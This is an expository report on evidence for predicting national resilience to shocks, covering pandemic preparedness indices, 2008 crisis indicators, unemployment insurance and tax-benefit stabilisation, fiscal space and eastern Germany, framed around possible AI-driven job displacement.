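The Global Health Security Index was first published in October 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic tested its rankings. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second. Within about a year, both had recorded some of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries.

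The most thorough early test was by Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in the *Lancet*. They estimated infections and deaths in 177 countries up to September 2021 and adjusted for conditions that governments could not quickly change. They adjusted infections for factors such as altitude, season, income and population density, and the share of infected people who died for factors such as age, body weight and air pollution. They then tested 28 indicators one at a time, using a Bonferroni-corrected significance threshold of 0.0018 (0.05/28).

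Neither the index, nor any of its components, nor measures of health-care capacity predicted infections or the fatality rate. Trust predicted infections but not the fatality rate. If the relationship is causal, raising trust in other people to at least Denmark's level everywhere would have cut global infections by 40% (uncertainty range 24% to 51%). Doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by 13%.

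Bollyky and colleagues stress that their study could not establish causes. People trust each other less in countries with more inequality and corruption, and testing each indicator separately cannot show which of these matters. Some of the trust surveys also took place after the pandemic began. Trust could plausibly have affected outcomes, since vaccination and distancing depend on people's cooperation, and among richer countries, those with more trust had higher vaccination rates. An unemployed clerk's benefit payment does not depend on her neighbours' behaviour in the same way, so the size of the trust effect probably does not apply to job loss.

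The case against the index weakened as better data arrived. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates in the larger EU countries and Britain. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates. Researchers could have concluded that preparedness was harmful, irrelevant or helpful, depending on the date they chose.

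Raw death counts made highly ranked countries look worse because these countries tend to have older populations, for whom COVID-19 was far more dangerous, and because they count deaths more completely. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) corrects for both. In reported figures for day 300, a higher index score was associated with a 3% higher death rate. After correction for missing deaths, the same difference in score was associated with a 7% lower rate, and after correction for age as well, a 10% lower rate.

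*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), an earlier reanalysis, covered 183 countries. The researchers estimated each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the normal number, and divided them by the deaths expected given its age structure. After adjustment for national income, every five extra points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. However, the result did not hold when they used excess death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. The index's website presents the study as evidence that preparedness saved lives. Some of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

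Age and under-reporting cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Bollyky and colleagues also corrected for both. They analyzed infections and the fatality rate separately, while the 2023 reanalysis used total excess deaths. Small advantages in both infections and the fatality rate could combine into a detectable difference in excess deaths.

Another possibility is that the index mostly measures wealth. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries and found that those with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies averaged 58 points and emerging ones 47, and within each group the relationship was weaker and mostly not statistically significant. With so few countries in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a modest real effect.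 They also used the 2021 edition of the index, so they did not strictly test whether scores published before the pandemic predicted deaths.

The index therefore performed better than it seemed to in 2020, but there is little evidence that it predicts deaths among countries of similar wealth. Comparisons of job loss can mislead in the same way as the early death counts. Unemployed people are more likely to register with a benefit office if they can claim something, so a country with generous benefits may record more unemployment than one where displaced workers are not counted.

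### Early warnings before 2008

In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel (2009) tested whether more than 60 possible causes, measured in 2006 or earlier, predicted how severe the crisis was in 107 countries. They combined the 2008 changes in output, share prices, exchange rates and credit ratings into one estimate of severity for each country, and could not link most of the popular explanations to it. In a 2011 update they again found few reliable indicators, although countries with current-account surpluses, which were net lenders to the rest of the world, seemed better protected.

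Jeffrey Frankel and George Saravelos (2012) replied to Rose and Spiegel in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?* They reviewed more than 80 papers on earlier crises and chose indicators to test from those that had worked. Central-bank reserves of foreign currency and movements in the real exchange rate had the best record. Reserves in 2007 consistently predicted which countries suffered in 2008–09. Frankel and Saravelos thought they had found stronger results partly because they dated the shock from late 2008 to early 2009, while Rose and Spiegel used annual figures.

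Their method avoids much of the multiple-testing problem because they chose the indicators using one set of crises and tested them on another. It also shows that Rose and Spiegel were too pessimistic, at least about financial crises. But reserves help a government defend its currency and pay foreign creditors, and there is no obvious reason they would help a displaced bookkeeper.

The same caution applies to the most consistent pattern in the European research. Net lending abroad and modest private borrowing were associated with better outcomes in several analyses, but all of them studied the same debt crisis, so they are not independent evidence about other shocks. Debt may still matter in a wave of AI displacement because it limits what governments and households can spend, but this needs separate testing.

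### Designs that give stronger evidence

Comparing regions within one country removes many rival explanations, because the regions share a currency, a legal system and most benefit rules. It also lets researchers measure the shock separately in each place. With the China trade shock, for example, they can estimate each area's exposure from the industries it had beforehand, as studies of American cities do. A simple version of the test is

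Δ*Y* = *a* + *bS* + *cI* + *d*(*S* × *I*) + error,

where Δ*Y* is the change in a region's employment, *S* is the size of its shock and *I* is the indicator's value beforehand. The coefficient *b* gives the harm from the shock when *I* is zero, and *d* shows whether the indicator changes that harm.

Suppose *I* is 1 for regions where most households have savings and 0 elsewhere, *b* is −0.4, *c* is 0 and *d* is 0.2. A 10% shock cuts employment by 4% in regions without savings and by 2% in regions with them. If *c* were positive and *d* were zero, regions with savings would do better even without a shock, but savings would not reduce the shock's effect. The EU studies had no separate measure of *S*, so their results could not distinguish these two cases.

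This design cannot test anything the regions share, such as national unemployment insurance. The regions also affect each other, since people who lose their jobs may move away and taxes from prosperous regions may pay for benefits in struggling ones.

Studies of matched displaced workers, such as the seven-country comparison by Bertheau and colleagues, compare people who experienced a similar shock. That makes the differences between countries more credible, but seven countries are too few to show which of their many policies caused those differences.

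Natural experiments come closest to isolating the effect of one policy. They use rules that treat nearly identical people differently for reasons unrelated to their prospects. For many years, the maximum duration of unemployment benefit in Germany rose sharply at certain ages. People who lost their jobs just after turning 42 could claim for up to 18 months, but those just under 42 could claim for only 12. *The Effects of Extended Unemployment Insurance over the Business Cycle* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender, 2012) compares people on either side of such thresholds over 20 years.

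Longer benefits kept people out of work somewhat longer, but this effect was no greater in recessions than in good times. Far more people used up their benefits in recessions, so extensions during those periods reached more people who still had no job. This is good evidence about how benefit duration affected recipients, but it does not show what would happen if a whole country extended benefits while millions of displaced workers competed for the same vacancies.

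### A checklist for judging a predictor

No predictor in the country studies passes all the checks below. Social protection spending has the best case among the predictors tested on the EU, because the data predate the crisis and there is a clear reason why it would work.

- **Timing.** Do all the data on the indicator come from before the shock?
- **Number of attempts.** How many indicators, outcomes and periods did the researchers try, and does the result survive a correction for all of them?
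- **Sample.** How many independent cases are there? For a national policy, count countries, not regions. Does the result hold without the one or two most extreme cases?
- **Size of the shock.** Did the researchers measure it separately from the harm that followed?
- **Outcome.** Do all the countries count it in the same way, and did the researchers choose the end date before seeing the results?
- **Similar cases.** Does the indicator still work among countries with similar incomes, or among regions of one country?
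- **New data.** Has it predicted the effects of a shock that played no part in its selection?
- **Mechanism.** Would the reason it worked still apply if the jobs never came back?

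## Measuring how much lost income social insurance replaces

Much of what governments spend on social protection goes on pensions, which a 40-year-old clerk who has lost her job cannot claim. The income stabilisation coefficient, the share of lost market income that taxes and benefits offset, measures her protection more directly:

coefficient = 1 − Δ*Y*/Δ*M*,

where Δ*M* is the fall in market income and Δ*Y* is the resulting fall in disposable income. If a household's pay falls by 100 euros and its disposable income by 60, the coefficient is 0.4, or 40%. For a national figure, researchers add up both falls across all households before dividing, so a household that loses more euros counts for more.

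In a stress test published by the Joint Research Centre in May 2026, Bornukova and Riera Mallol (2026) simulated rises in unemployment in all 27 EU countries. They found that taxes and benefits absorbed about 44% of the lost market income, ranging from 17% in Bulgaria to 61% in Belgium. Taxes and social security contributions accounted for 70% of this effect and benefits for 30%.

At these averages, a household that loses 1,000 euros of pay bears 560 euros of the loss itself. It owes 308 euros less in taxes and contributions and receives 132 euros in benefits. The government absorbs that 440 euros through lost revenue and extra spending.

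### How the simulation works

The stress test used EUROMOD, a computer model of the tax and benefit rules in every EU country. For each household in a national income survey, the model calculates the taxes and contributions it owes, the benefits it qualifies for, and the income it has left. Researchers then change the data, for example by recording some employees as unemployed and removing their wages, and run the model again. The differences between the two runs are Δ*M* and Δ*Y*.

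Suppose the clerk has a partner who still works. The model checks whether the clerk has paid contributions for long enough to claim unemployment insurance and reduces the couple's tax bill. It then checks whether their remaining income is low enough for social assistance or housing benefit. A comparison of national benefit rates alone would miss most of these interactions.

Researchers usually assume that everyone claims the benefits they qualify for and pays the taxes they owe. *The Extent and Composition of Automatic Stabilization in EU Countries* (Coady, De Poli and colleagues, 2023) says its estimates therefore show the intended effect of the rules. The estimates also cover only the first round of a shock. They exclude later job losses, such as that of a shop assistant laid off because workers who had already lost their jobs stopped spending.

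The results also depend on whose wages the researchers remove. Some earlier studies treated people who were already unemployed as typical of those about to lose their jobs, although many of the already unemployed had used up their benefits. In *Welfare compensation for unemployment in the Great Recession*, Fernandez Salgado, Figari and colleagues (2012) used labour force surveys to identify people who had lost work between 2008 and 2009, then matched them to workers in the income data with similar characteristics, such as age, education and industry. An analyst preparing for AI could do the same with clerical and professional workers, but would have to forecast which occupations will lose jobs.

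### Estimates for Europe and the United States

*Automatic stabilizers and economic crisis* (Dolls, Fuest and Peichl, 2012) compared the EU with the United States under two simulated shocks, one that cut all market incomes by the same proportion and another that raised unemployment. *The Role of Income Support Systems as Income Stabilizers* (Dolls and Lay, 2023) studied the EU and Britain, and varied the size, length and suddenness of the rise in unemployment.

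| Study | Simulated shock | Europe | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolls and colleagues | Equal percentage fall in all market incomes | 38% | 32% |
| Dolls and colleagues | Higher unemployment | 47% | 34% |
| Coady and colleagues | 5% fall in all market incomes | 41% | – |
| Dolls and Lay | Higher unemployment, four versions | 36–52% | – |
| Bornukova and Riera Mallol | Higher unemployment | 44% | – |

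Taxes and benefits absorbed a larger share of lost income in Europe than in the United States, by six percentage points for the income shock and 13 for the unemployment shock. The two tax systems cushioned a general pay cut to a fairly similar degree, but European benefits replaced more of the income that people lost when they became unemployed.

The American figures are old, and there is no close modern equivalent. East and Simon used survey data from 1996 to 2013 to follow Americans who lost their jobs (*The safety net and job loss*, 2024). Cash and near-cash programmes replaced 32% of their lost income over two years, and 97% of that money came from unemployment insurance. The similarity to the 34% in the table is a coincidence, because East and Simon measured benefits people reported receiving and did not count lower taxes. According to the Upjohn Institute's *Implicit Insurance in the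 United States* (2025), US research as of April 2025 had generally not combined taxes, benefits and households' own responses in a single dataset. The institute describes a project to do so with Census Bureau records.

A single figure per country can also be misleading, because the share of lost income that a system replaces can vary with the type of crisis. In simulations of several types of crisis, the French system cushioned 38% to 73% of income losses, according to EconPol's *British Welfare State Cushions About 36 Percent of Income Losses*. The range for Germany was only 53% to 63%.

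### Lower taxes do not pay the rent

The coefficient can look fairly high even when a displaced worker has no income at all. Suppose a clerk who lives alone earns 3,000 euros a month, pays 900 in tax and contributions, and takes home 2,100. She loses her job and gets no benefits. Her market income has fallen by 3,000 euros and her disposable income by 2,100, so her coefficient is 30%. That 30% comes entirely from the 900 euros she no longer pays in tax and contributions, which she never had available for rent.

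For job loss, measuring benefits against lost take-home pay is therefore more informative. On average in the EU, a household that loses 1,000 euros of gross pay loses 692 euros after tax. Benefits of 132 euros replace 19% of that.

Benefits may do better than this for people who have just lost a job. Dolls and Lay, using different assumptions about who became unemployed and for how long, found that unemployment insurance was the most important stabiliser in most countries. When Coady and colleagues simulated only a rise in unemployment, they found that unemployment benefits absorbed 11% of the loss across the EU, ranging from under 1% in Romania, Poland and Croatia to 31% in Finland. They simulated the rise by giving more weight to people already out of work, and the survey data for those three countries contained few people receiving the benefit. The overall coefficient is better established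 than the split between taxes and benefits.

The split matters most for low earners, who have little tax to save. Coady and colleagues found almost the same total for the poorest and richest fifths of households, but with very different sources:

| Share of a 5% income shock absorbed, EU, 2019 | Poorest fifth | Richest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Income taxes | 12.5% | 34.8% |
| Benefits | About 16% | 0.1% |
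| Total, including social contributions | 41.8% | 42.5% |

If nobody claimed the benefits, the total for the poorest fifth would drop to about 26%, while the total for the richest would hardly change. Bornukova and Riera Mallol found the same reversal in their unemployment shocks and concluded that the most vulnerable countries are those where benefits provide the least stabilisation.

The coefficient also leaves out payments that stay the same when wages fall, such as a grandparent's pension or a universal child benefit. These can help support a household, so Coady and colleagues also calculated the percentage fall in disposable income for each 1% fall in market income, which was 0.65% in the EU. Romania ranked near the middle on the coefficient but had the second-largest fall on this measure, because its households receive relatively little from such payments, while French households receive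 much more.

### When benefits run out

Dolls and Lay tested a one-year shock that added one percentage point to unemployment and a two-year shock that added five points. With job losses spread over the period, taxes and benefits absorbed about 41% of the smaller shock and 36% of the larger. When all the losses came in the first month, the figures were 52% and 43%. The shares were higher when losses were sudden because people spent more of the simulated period on benefits, so they do not show that displaced workers are better off losing their jobs all at once.

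The larger shock scored worse mainly because more people used up their unemployment insurance. Bornukova and Riera Mallol found that the size of the shock alone made little difference to the coefficient, so how long people stay unemployed may matter more than size for AI displacement. Dolls and Lay's longest scenario lasts two years, which could be too short to cover the unemployment of a clerk whose occupation is disappearing.

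Social assistance absorbed at most about 3% of the lost income in any of the four versions, partly because it usually depends on household income. In Germany, only about 30% of people whose insurance expired during the longer shock then received social assistance. Since 2014, stabilisation in the EU has shifted somewhat from unemployment benefits towards social assistance and housing benefits, according to Bornukova and Riera Mallol. A displaced clerk with a working partner may therefore have less protection than before, even in a country where total stabilisation has not changed.

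The flow model used earlier for unemployment rates can roughly estimate how many claimants would run out of benefits before finding work. If a share *f* of unemployed people find work each month, the share still looking after *n* months is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The table uses the earlier values of *f*, 24% for normal hiring and 16% for slower hiring. The maximum benefit durations for European countries come from *Insurance against risk?* (Bedük, Fasang and colleagues, 2025), and those for US states come from the sources discussed below.

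| Maximum duration | Where | Still unemployed when benefits end, normal hiring | Slower hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | Florida, Kentucky, North Carolina | 47% | 62% |
| 14 weeks | Alabama | 41% | 57% |
| 26 weeks | Most US states | 19% | 35% |
| 30 weeks | Massachusetts | 15% | 30% |
| 1 year | Germany | 4% | 12% |
| 2 years | Denmark, Finland | Under 1% | 2% |

These figures are probably too low for displaced workers, because people who have been unemployed for a long time tend to find work more slowly, and many qualify for less than the maximum.

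American households' income fell after a job loss, and then by a further 13% when unemployment benefits ended, according to research by Rothstein and Valletta described in Equitable Growth's *The importance of unemployment benefits for protecting against income drops*. Food assistance replaced only about 2% of the income households had before the job loss, and that share did not rise when unemployment benefits stopped.

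Long-serving workers who lose their jobs often earn less in their next one, sometimes for many years. IZA World of Labor's *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?* notes that this risk is often poorly insured. Unemployment benefits normally stop once the new job starts. A stress test that treats everyone as either fully paid or unemployed will miss the lost income of a clerk who returns to work at 70% of her old wage.

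Households also cut their spending more when they are out of work for longer. Coady and colleagues estimated that only 15% of a fall in market income in the EU would turn into lower consumption, because taxes and benefits absorb part of the fall and households cover much of the rest from savings or borrowing. They assumed that the loss was temporary and that households would cut spending by 26 cents for every euro of disposable income they lost. If savings ran out and households had to cut spending euro for euro, shops and other local businesses would lose sales equal to 59% of the fall in market income.

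### Who receives nothing in the United States

The recipiency rate is the share of unemployed people who receive unemployment benefits. The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence* reports that the U.S. rate was close to a record low in May 2026. The U.S. Department of Labor counted about 1.8 million people on regular state benefits in the week ending August 1, 2026. In a labour force of about 170 million, an unemployment rate of 4% to 4.5% would mean 6.8 to 7.7 million unemployed people, which would put the recipiency rate at roughly a quarter.

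The rate for displaced workers is probably higher, because the unemployed also include people who resigned or are looking for their first job, few of whom qualify. But many displaced workers do not qualify either. States generally require a minimum amount of earnings over about 12 months. They also usually exclude the self-employed, so a freelance translator who loses her clients to AI would normally get no benefits. About 16.5 million people were self-employed in 2025, according to Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance*.

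Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* cites a 2022 government finding that almost 75% of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied for benefits, and attributes this partly to confusing rules and complicated applications. Equitable Growth, a Washington research organisation, campaigns for more generous benefits, but state figures also suggest that claims do not reliably rise with unemployment. In Florida, unemployment rose from 3.4% to 4.3% during 2025, while the number of people who applied and qualified fell by 12.8%, according to NELP's *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up With the Rise in Unemployment*. In Arkansas, West Virginia and Arizona, unemployment rose by more than half a percentage point, while the number of people collecting benefits fell by over 20%.

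Recipiency can rise quickly if the law changes. During the pandemic, Congress opened benefits to self-employed and gig workers, and the national rate reached as much as 88%. The rate was 90% in California but only 25% in Florida, where more than a fifth of claimants ran out of benefits in 2020. A simulation that assumes everyone claims would greatly overstate the protection in a state like Florida. An analyst should at least repeat the calculation with each state's observed recipiency rate.

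### What American claimants receive

Each state sets its own formula and maximum payment for unemployment benefits. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2025) shows that Alabama calculates a worker's weekly benefit by dividing her average quarterly pay in her two highest-paid quarters by 26. Since a quarter has 13 weeks, this is half her average weekly wage in those quarters. But the state caps the benefit at $275 a week. A clerk who earned $1,000 a week would receive $275, or 27.5% of her old pay, for at most 14 weeks, for a maximum total of $3,850.

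Virginia caps unemployment benefits at $478 a week, according to the Virginia Employment Commission. Thomas & Company's *Industry News & Updates* (2026) reports that Oregon's cap rose in June 2026 to $902, which is 64% of the state's average weekly wage. A software developer who earned $2,000 a week would get at most 14% of her old pay in Alabama, 24% in Virginia and 45% in Oregon. Low caps could matter more in an AI shock than they did when factories closed, because many of the workers most exposed to AI earn above-average pay.

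Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, though Equitable Growth lists a maximum of 12 weeks in Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina. Only Massachusetts pays for longer than 26 weeks, according to *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* by CBPP, a Washington think tank. Its limit is 30 weeks while unemployment in any of its metropolitan areas is above 5.1%, as it has been since April 2025. A joint federal and state programme can add 13 to 20 weeks where unemployment is high, but CBPP reports that it is not active in any state.

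It is not clear whether the American system treats poorer workers worse overall. In *How Well Insured are Job Losers?*, an earlier draft of their study, East and Simon (2020) concluded that the neediest had less insurance than middle and higher earners. In the published article, they call the safety net generally progressive, with important gaps for some disadvantaged groups.

### Checking simulations against actual losses

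Bedük and colleagues measured how household incomes changed after job loss in four countries between 1990 and 2018. They studied people who went from work to at least three months of unemployment in a year. In the first year, disposable household income fell by 17% in Britain and by 5% to 6% in Denmark, Finland and Germany. British unemployment benefit replaced about 20% of previous earnings on average, compared with about 60% in Germany and Finland and 80% in Denmark.

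The ranking fits the idea that better benefits protect incomes, but in all four countries new jobs replaced more of the lost earnings than benefits did. Income losses also faded over time. Both results might not hold if many people with similar skills lost their jobs at once. A country that appeared to protect incomes well may have done so largely because employers were still hiring, and its benefits would have to replace more income if hiring stopped.

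### Why short-time work suits temporary shocks

Under a short-time work scheme, an employer that has lost business cuts hours instead of dismissing staff, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Germany's version is called *Kurzarbeit*. Suppose a machinist earns 3,000 euros a month and her factory halves her hours. If the scheme replaces 60% of the 1,500 euros she has lost, she receives 2,400 euros in all. When orders return, the factory can restore her hours without finding and training someone new.

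Short-time work schemes probably helped limit unemployment in Germany in 2008–09. Fernandez Salgado and colleagues point out that German unemployment rose little compared with the fall in output, which they attribute partly to short-time work but also to lower productivity, reduced earnings and early retirement. Eichhorst, Krause-Pilatus and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Income Support Systems as Elements of Crisis Resilience in Europe*, treat job retention as a separate layer of protection that comes before social assistance.

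An invoice clerk whose hours were cut because software does half her work would get the same payment, but her employer has no reason to restore her hours and little reason to keep her once the subsidy ends. Short-time work could still help if she used the free hours to train, or if the firm planned to move her to another department.

Research cited by Coady and colleagues found that existing taxes and benefits absorbed 37% of the EU's income shock in 2020 and emergency measures another 37%. Job-retention schemes were important that year, so the result is a poor guide to permanent displacement. A stress test for AI should count short-time payments only for a limited period, and only for jobs that are likely to come back. Officials may struggle to tell which jobs those are, especially if firms automate during a recession.

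### Do generous benefits slow re-employment?

Someone with a year of benefits can afford to turn down a job that someone with 12 weeks would have to accept. If generous benefits keep people out of work for longer, they replace some income that recipients would otherwise have earned. EUROMOD simulations hold people's behaviour fixed, so the coefficient does not account for this effect.

The effect appears real but modest, even in recessions, as the German study of age thresholds found. Equitable Growth cites a study of California records from 2000 to 2020 that found little effect on how much people worked.

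Suppose generous benefits had a modest effect, reducing the monthly job-finding rate by a tenth, from 24% to 21.6%. This reduction is an assumption, not an estimate. In the flow model, the average spell of unemployment would then lengthen from 4.2 to 4.6 months, and the unemployment rate would rise from 4.0% to 4.4%. But every claimant would receive income support while unemployed.

Benefits that discourage job search may reduce employment less when jobs are scarce. If 100 people apply for ten vacancies and one of them searches less, another applicant probably gets the job, and total employment hardly changes.

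A longer job search can also lead to a better job. Equitable Growth reports that workers in North Carolina ended up in less suitable and lower-paid jobs after the state cut benefits in 2013. Parolin and Pignatti found in *Optimal Unemployment Insurance with Program Interactions* (2024) that more generous US unemployment insurance reduced the use of food assistance in the short term and Social Security in the long term. These reductions offset some of the cost of the insurance and may mean that fewer people stop working permanently.

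The objection is strongest when a displaced worker spends the extra months looking for a job that no longer exists. A bookkeeper could use up a year of benefits applying for bookkeeping jobs while AI reduces the number available. Denmark, which replaces up to 80% of earnings for as long as two years, also spends 1.5% to 2% of GDP on active labour market policies such as training and job-search help, according to Bedük and colleagues. Britain spends 0.2% to 0.5%. Danish workers lose relatively little income after job loss, but with so few countries to compare, we cannot separate the effect of the benefits from that of the active policies.

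## Measuring whether a government can afford the response

Benefits protect a displaced worker only while the government can keep paying them. A government that can borrow cheaply can cover lost revenue and extra claims for years and also fund new programmes, but one that can't may have to cut benefits while people are still losing their jobs.

Fiscal space is the room a government has to spend more or tax less without losing access to affordable borrowing. Nobody knows in advance how much debt lenders will accept, so analysts estimate fiscal space using several indirect measures.

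| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to GDP | Past borrowing compared with the size of the economy | Ignores interest rates and the currency of the debt |
| Interest relative to revenue | How much tax income is already committed to lenders | Reacts slowly, because old debt keeps its old interest rate until it matures |
| Credit rating | A rating agency's opinion of the risk of default | Partly reflects national wealth and institutions, and can be wrong |
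| Borrowing in one's own currency | Whether the central bank could supply the money to repay lenders | Relying on the central bank can cause inflation |
| Rainy-day funds | Savings the government can spend without asking lenders | Run out if the loss of revenue is permanent |

A government can look strong on one measure and weak on another. In 2010, Spain owed less relative to its GDP than Britain did, but lenders soon demanded much higher interest from Spain, which borrowed in euros that its central bank could not freely create. Japan's debt was more than twice its GDP in 2019, yet its early pandemic package was among the ten largest in a group of 30 mostly rich countries.

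The United States borrows in dollars and has usually found willing lenders. Equitable Growth's *Perceived fiscal space and the case for automatic stabilizers* notes that demand for US government bonds stayed strong in 2008–10 while federal debt rose from 39% to 61% of GDP. Interest rates were very low then, but in fiscal year 2025 net interest cost the federal government roughly $1 trillion, nearly a fifth of its revenue.

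### Debt and recovery from financial crises

The best evidence that low debt helps comes from *Fiscal Space and the Aftermath of Financial Crises* (Romer and Romer, 2019). Romer and Romer studied the same 30 countries from 1980 to 2017. They scored each country's financial distress from 0 to 15, with 7 marking the start of a moderate crisis, using twice-yearly reports from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They then estimated the path of GDP over the next five years and tested whether it depended on how much the government had owed beforehand.

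After a crisis that reached 7, GDP typically fell by about 7% in countries with debt of around 95% of GDP, but by less than 1% in countries with debt of around 25%. Budget decisions probably explain much of the gap. Governments with low debt added tax cuts and spending worth 2% to 3% of GDP, beyond what happened automatically, while those with high debt tightened their budgets by more than 3% of GDP.

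The size of the effect is uncertain because a deep recession can also cause financial distress. Leaving out Greece, whose collapse was extreme, weakened the results somewhat but did not overturn them. Low debt can also rise quickly. Iceland's government debt was 29% of GDP at the end of 2007. After the state took over the country's main banks, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that the debt would reach 109% of GDP in 2009. AI displacement would probably reduce fiscal space more slowly, unless unpaid mortgages and business loans also caused banks to fail.

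### Whether lenders or politicians set the limit

A heavily indebted government might cut spending because nobody will lend to it, or because its ministers believe that debt is dangerous. Romer and Romer tried to separate these explanations. If lenders were the main constraint, debt should stop predicting the response once the analysis includes direct measures of a country's ability to borrow. When they added the interest rate on government bonds, the credit rating and whether the country was in an IMF programme, the link between debt and the response weakened by only about 20%.

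They also read Economist Intelligence Unit reports written during 22 severe crises. Governments eventually turned to austerity in 19 of them. Trouble borrowing contributed to 14 of these decisions and was the main reason for at least half of the 14. In roughly half of the 19 cases, policymakers' ideas mattered more than trouble borrowing. Lenders forced Spain and Italy to make cuts after 2008, but Britain switched to severe austerity in 2010 even though it could still borrow easily.

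This evidence may understate the power of lenders. A government that cuts spending just before lenders pull back appears to have acted freely, though fear of losing access to credit may have driven the decision. Still, the evidence shows that financial ratios are not enough. An analyst should also record any legal limits on deficits and what the government did in its last recession, since a country may be able to borrow more but refuse to do so. Spending cuts during a wave of job loss could also have political effects that worsen the crisis.

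### Credit ratings and pandemic support

During the pandemic, countries' credit ratings predicted the size of their fiscal support, while their debt had no clear relationship with it. Romer (2021), in *The Fiscal Policy Response to the Pandemic*, compared the support that the 30 countries had announced by the end of July 2020. The support averaged 5.2% of GDP, up from 1.4% early in the 2008 crisis. A country rated AA at the end of 2019 had a package 1.4 percentage points of GDP larger, on average, than one rated A with the same debt.

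*The Determinants of Fiscal and Monetary Policies During the Covid-19 Crisis* (Benmelech and Tzur-Ilan, 2020) found a similar pattern in 85 countries, using measures announced by early May 2020. It split the countries into richer and poorer halves by GDP per person. Only some countries reported how much of their support went to households.

| Support as a share of GDP | Richer half | Poorer half |
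|---|---|---|
| Fiscal measures, excluding guarantees | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| Support for households, where reported | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Government guarantees | 4.8% | 0.6% |

*COVID-19, Fiscal Stimulus and Credit Ratings* (2020) finds that a country's credit rating was the most consistent predictor of its stimulus, even after accounting for income per person. It estimates that each step down in rating went with a package smaller by 0.3% of GDP and a delay of 1.7 days. The delay hardly matters to a household, but the smaller package does, since a country five steps below another would have spent less by 1.5% of GDP.

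Agencies issued these credit ratings before the pandemic, early enough for them to serve as predictors. The ratings are still hard to interpret, because an agency considers a country's wealth, institutions and record of repayment, any of which could affect support directly. A finance ministry that wanted to improve its capacity could not tell from these results which of the three to work on.

Debt may also matter more in an AI shock than it did in 2020. Romer suggests that governments may have stopped worrying so much about debt, or that the pandemic was frightening enough to override the worry. Job losses spread over several years might not cause the same alarm. A study she cites, by Apeti and others, found that countries with less debt relative to their tax revenue gave more support. This ratio could be especially useful for an AI shock, because it rises when tax revenue falls, even without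 new borrowing.

### When a town loses its tax base

A national government with plenty of fiscal space may still have towns that cannot pay for their schools. Feler and Senses (2017), in *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, studied American areas that faced growing competition from Chinese imports. As incomes fell, house prices and business activity declined relative to other areas. Because American local governments depend heavily on property and sales taxes, those in the affected areas collected less revenue and had less to spend on public services. Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022), in *A Replication of “Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods”*, constructed the sample in other ways and found that the results generally held.

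People who cannot afford to leave bear the consequences. IZA, a labour research institute in Bonn, notes that low-skilled workers face the greatest obstacles to moving, so the gaps between places widen in both incomes and services. Feler and Senses also found that state and federal governments had only a limited ability to smooth local shocks.

A local test should therefore start with how much revenue comes from property, sales and income taxes, and how much from national grants. Grants are steadier if the national government sets them according to need. In places with many office jobs, the test should also allow for falling property values. An insurer that replaces half its clerks may give up half its floors, and the city will eventually collect less tax on the building.

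Reserves can make up for lost revenue only temporarily. A city with a rainy-day fund worth 10% of annual spending could cover a 5% revenue gap for two years. If the tax base has not recovered by then, the city has to raise taxes or cut services, because most American cities and states must balance their operating budgets.

### Eastern Germany after 1990

The shock in eastern Germany was both fast and permanent, unlike any in the earlier table. In July 1990, the West German mark replaced the eastern currency, and employers had to pay existing wages at a rate of one to one. Eastern factories suddenly had to compete with western ones while paying wages in a strong currency, and most could not. Employment fell by more than a third in four years, from nearly 10 million in 1989 to a little over 6 million in 1993.

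Net public transfers to eastern Germany cost roughly 4% to 5% of western Germany's GDP a year during the 1990s. Taxes and social insurance contributions paid for part of this, and the government borrowed the rest. German public debt rose from about 40% of GDP in 1991 to about 60% by the end of the decade.

That money paid for unemployment benefits, early retirement, temporary jobs and higher pensions, as well as new roads, telephone lines and hospital equipment. Household incomes held up far better than employment. Life expectancy in the east was about three years lower than in the west in 1990, and most of the gap later closed, especially for women. Diets, medicine and air quality also changed, so the transfers cannot explain all of that improvement.

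The transfers did not create enough lasting jobs, though it is impossible to know how the east would have fared with smaller ones. Official unemployment in the east was still close to 20% in 2005. In the decades after reunification, over a million more people moved west than east, many of them young. Output per person climbed quickly to about two-thirds of the western level by the mid-1990s, but the gap closed more slowly after that. Policy caused part of the original damage, because the currency conversion and the wage rises that followed priced many firms out of the market.

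Germany could afford its transfers to the east partly because there were about four westerners for every easterner. If a shock had instead hit half the population, and the other half had provided the same support per person, it would have cost the paying half about four times as much, or 16% to 20% of their GDP. If AI job losses spread across a whole country, its government will have no unaffected region to draw on.

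### How AI could shrink the tax base

Most rich countries depend heavily on taxing work. In OECD revenue statistics for 2022, personal income tax and social security contributions raised about two-thirds of tax revenue in the United States and Germany, about 60% in Japan, and about half in France and Britain. These figures overstate the share that comes from labour, because people also pay income tax on pensions, dividends and capital gains.

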